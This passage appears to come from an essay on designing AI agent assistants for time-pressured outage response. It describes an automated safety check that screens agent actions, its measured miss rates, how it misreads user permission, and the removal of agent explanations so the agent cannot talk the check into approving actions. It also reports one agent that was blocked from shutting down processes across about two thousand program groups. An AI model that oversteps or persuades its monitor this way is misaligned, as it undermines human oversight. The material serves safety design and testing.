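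Designers can also limit prompts to actions that are hard to undo. Claude Code's automatic mode works partly this way. The agent can read files and edit those within its project without further checks, since the user can see and reverse the edits. Another AI model checks most other actions before they run, using more than twenty rules against actions such as deleting stored data, switching off logging or releasing software to live systems. At Anthropic, it once stopped an agent from shutting down processes across roughly two thousand groups of running programs.

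The check has two stages. A fast filter blocks an action when in doubt, and a slower one re-examines whatever the first one flags. On 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff, the fast filter alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the two stages together blocked 0.4%. But in a small set of 52 real cases, adding the slower stage raised the share of dangerous actions that got through from 6.6% to 17%.

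A deadline changes this trade-off. Suppose an agent takes 30 harmless actions in ten minutes and each block takes 40 seconds of the engineer's time. The fast filter would take about 102 seconds on average, and the full check about five. A team might accept the fast filter's longer delay for an agent that can delete customer records, but not for one that only restarts services. Both delays would probably be longer in practice, because ordinary repairs to a live system look more like the actions the check is meant to block.

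In most of the missed cases that Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly classified it as permitted by the user. One user had asked the agent to clean up some proposed code changes, and the check treated this as permission to overwrite the history of those changes. An engineer can make such mistakes less likely by typing "restart the second payment server and change nothing else" instead of "fix payments".

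The automated check receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent could not use them to persuade the check to approve an action. When Anthropic included them, along with the results of earlier actions, the check was worse at catching agents that overstepped. People might also judge an action better if the prompt showed its effects before the agent's reasons for it, but this is a guess, because Anthropic tested only the automated check.

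When the check blocks an action, the agent normally looks for a safer one. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval, or shuts down if no user is there. At a false-block rate of 0.4%, it would take about 5,000 harmless actions to reach 20 blocks, so chance alone will rarely trigger either limit. But an agent may try several versions of the same repair, so blocks can come in clusters, and three could easily happen within a minute of an outage.

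The engineer would then have to start approving commands in the middle of the emergency, without having followed what the agent had done. During an outage, it would probably help to pause the agent at that point and describe each of the three blocked actions in one line. The engineer could then approve one, change the plan or take over. Anthropic's articles don't report how often the limits take effect, how well users review actions afterwards, or whether other limits would work better.

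### Do these safeguards push people out of the loop?

Mitchell and colleagues extend Bainbridge's warning about lost practice to AI agents, arguing that using agents weakens the abilities people need to oversee them. People also lose track of what is happening and become used to accepting suggestions. An automated check could make this worse by leaving the operator with nothing to do until the hardest moment. For example, the fallback after three blocks calls on the engineer just when the agent is stuck.

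One argument for removing approval prompts is that they provide no oversight if nobody reads them. Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw, so removing the prompts would have lost little protection. Prompts also take time that the engineer could spend looking at the system.

Both arguments can be right. The reply shows that frequent prompts are a poor way to catch dangerous commands, but an engineer who sees no prompts may still not understand the system well enough to take over. That depends on what the engineer does with the time saved. Someone who watches the error graphs may be better prepared than someone clicking "approve", and someone who answers email may be worse prepared than either.

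Mitchell and colleagues propose alternatives to more prompts, including automated checks, batch review and limits that reserve people's attention for decisions that need judgement. They also recommend breaks, regular practice without AI, sharing long tasks among several people, and planting known errors to see whether reviewers notice. These ideas draw on research into other kinds of automation, and the paper does not test them with AI agents.

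Some of these safeguards would waste time in an emergency. Planted errors, for example, belong in practice sessions, not real outages. Companies could also misuse records of how long people take to review each action. Mitchell and colleagues describe such monitoring as workplace surveillance and warn that people may start adjusting their work to suit the measure. For example, a reviewer who knows that quick approvals look careless can wait ten seconds before clicking.

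### A design for the ten-minute outage

Suppose the online shop now designs an assistant for its on-call engineer. Before any outage, the team lists which alarms may interrupt, which repairs the assistant may make by itself, and which actions are hard to undo. It also puts a stop control on the engineer's main screen.

When the payment service fails, the agent starts reading logs and the engineer looks at the graphs. The engineer types a short guess at the cause, and the agent then gives its diagnosis and recommends an action in no more than 50 words. Later findings appear as a small mark beside the graphs, but the agent interrupts at once if a finding involves the loss of more than about 17 orders a minute. The engineer approves one plan for the repair, and the agent asks again only before a step that is hard to undo.

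The repair takes two minutes, so a new diagnosis after minute eight is too late to use. From then on, the assistant reports only that the repair is failing or doing harm. This follows the same idea as holding back alerts during take-off.

The following comparison uses the earlier reading speed of 240 words a minute. The other numbers are invented.

| Use of the engineer's time | Without the safeguards | With the safeguards |
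|---|---|---|
| Three questions and answers | 315 seconds (300 words each) | 128 seconds (50 words each) |
| Messages the engineer did not ask for | 50 seconds (ten messages) | 20 seconds (two messages) |
| Approvals | 120 seconds (20 quick prompts) | 80 seconds (one plan and one risky step) |
| Total | 485 seconds | 228 seconds |
| Left for everything else | 115 seconds | 372 seconds |

Most of the time saved comes from shorter answers, which are also the easiest change to make. Changing the approvals saves less time, but the engineer spends 40 seconds on each one instead of six and so has a better chance of noticing a mistake.

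The evidence for the parts of this design varies a great deal:

| Safeguard | Main drawback | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| A mark that the engineer opens when ready | The engineer may open it too late | Tested with people, in a video game |
| Interruptions only above a set cost | The team must estimate the costs | Calculated from a formula and office records |
| No new diagnoses near the deadline | It may hide a useful finding | Borrowed from aviation |
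| Short answers with the action first | Reasons take another request | Estimated from reading speed |
| The engineer's own guess first | It can take several seconds | Tested with people, on timed puzzles |
| One plan, with prompts for risky steps | The agent may depart from the plan | Proposed, not tested under a deadline |
| Automated checks on other actions | They miss some dangerous actions | Tested on recorded and simulated actions |

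### How to test it

The shop could test the design with simulated outages. Engineers would work under three conditions: with their usual tools and colleagues but no AI, with an ordinary assistant, and with the redesigned one. Comparing the first two conditions would show whether an assistant helps, and comparing the last two would show whether the safeguards help. Each engineer should face different faults of similar difficulty, in a random order.

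*Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) is a useful model for the shop's test. In the study, 47 people handled faults in a simulated chemical plant, some with AI support and some without. The study recorded response times, accuracy, workload, eye movements and how well people understood the situation. The AI improved performance and reduced workload. The abstract also reports that people understood the situation better, but the introduction warns that their understanding may have worsened and that they may have relied on the AI too much. The shop should therefore decide before the test which measures will count as success.

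The main measure should be the time until the engineer makes the correct repair. The shop should report what share of engineers had made the correct repair by each minute, especially by minute ten, because an average of only the successful attempts could make a condition look fast when its slow engineers never finished. It should count wrong repairs separately. The assistant should give a wrong diagnosis in some of the outages, since a test with perfect advice can't detect overreliance.

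To measure missed events, the researchers could make a second service fail at a set time and record whether the engineer notices within a minute. Some failures should begin while a message from the assistant is on the screen and others when no message is showing. The condition without AI should include failures at the same times, because engineers also miss things when they work alone.

An eye tracker can record how long engineers look at the assistant and their longest stretch without looking at the monitoring screen. Because people can look at a screen without taking it in, the researchers should also ask an occasional quick question, such as which service has the most errors. Abbas and colleagues used a similar method. These questions also interrupt the engineers, so every condition needs the same number.

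If 60% of engineers made the correct repair in time with the ordinary assistant, and the redesign raised this to 80%, the shop would need about 80 attempts in each condition for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Three conditions would require 240 attempts, or 40 engineers handling six outages each. The number needed would be somewhat different in practice, because attempts by the same engineer tend to resemble each other.

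If the test succeeded, the shop could then find out which safeguard had helped by restoring one old feature at a time, starting with the 300-word answers. If engineers with the long answers repaired the service just as quickly and missed no more failures, the length limit would not be worth keeping.
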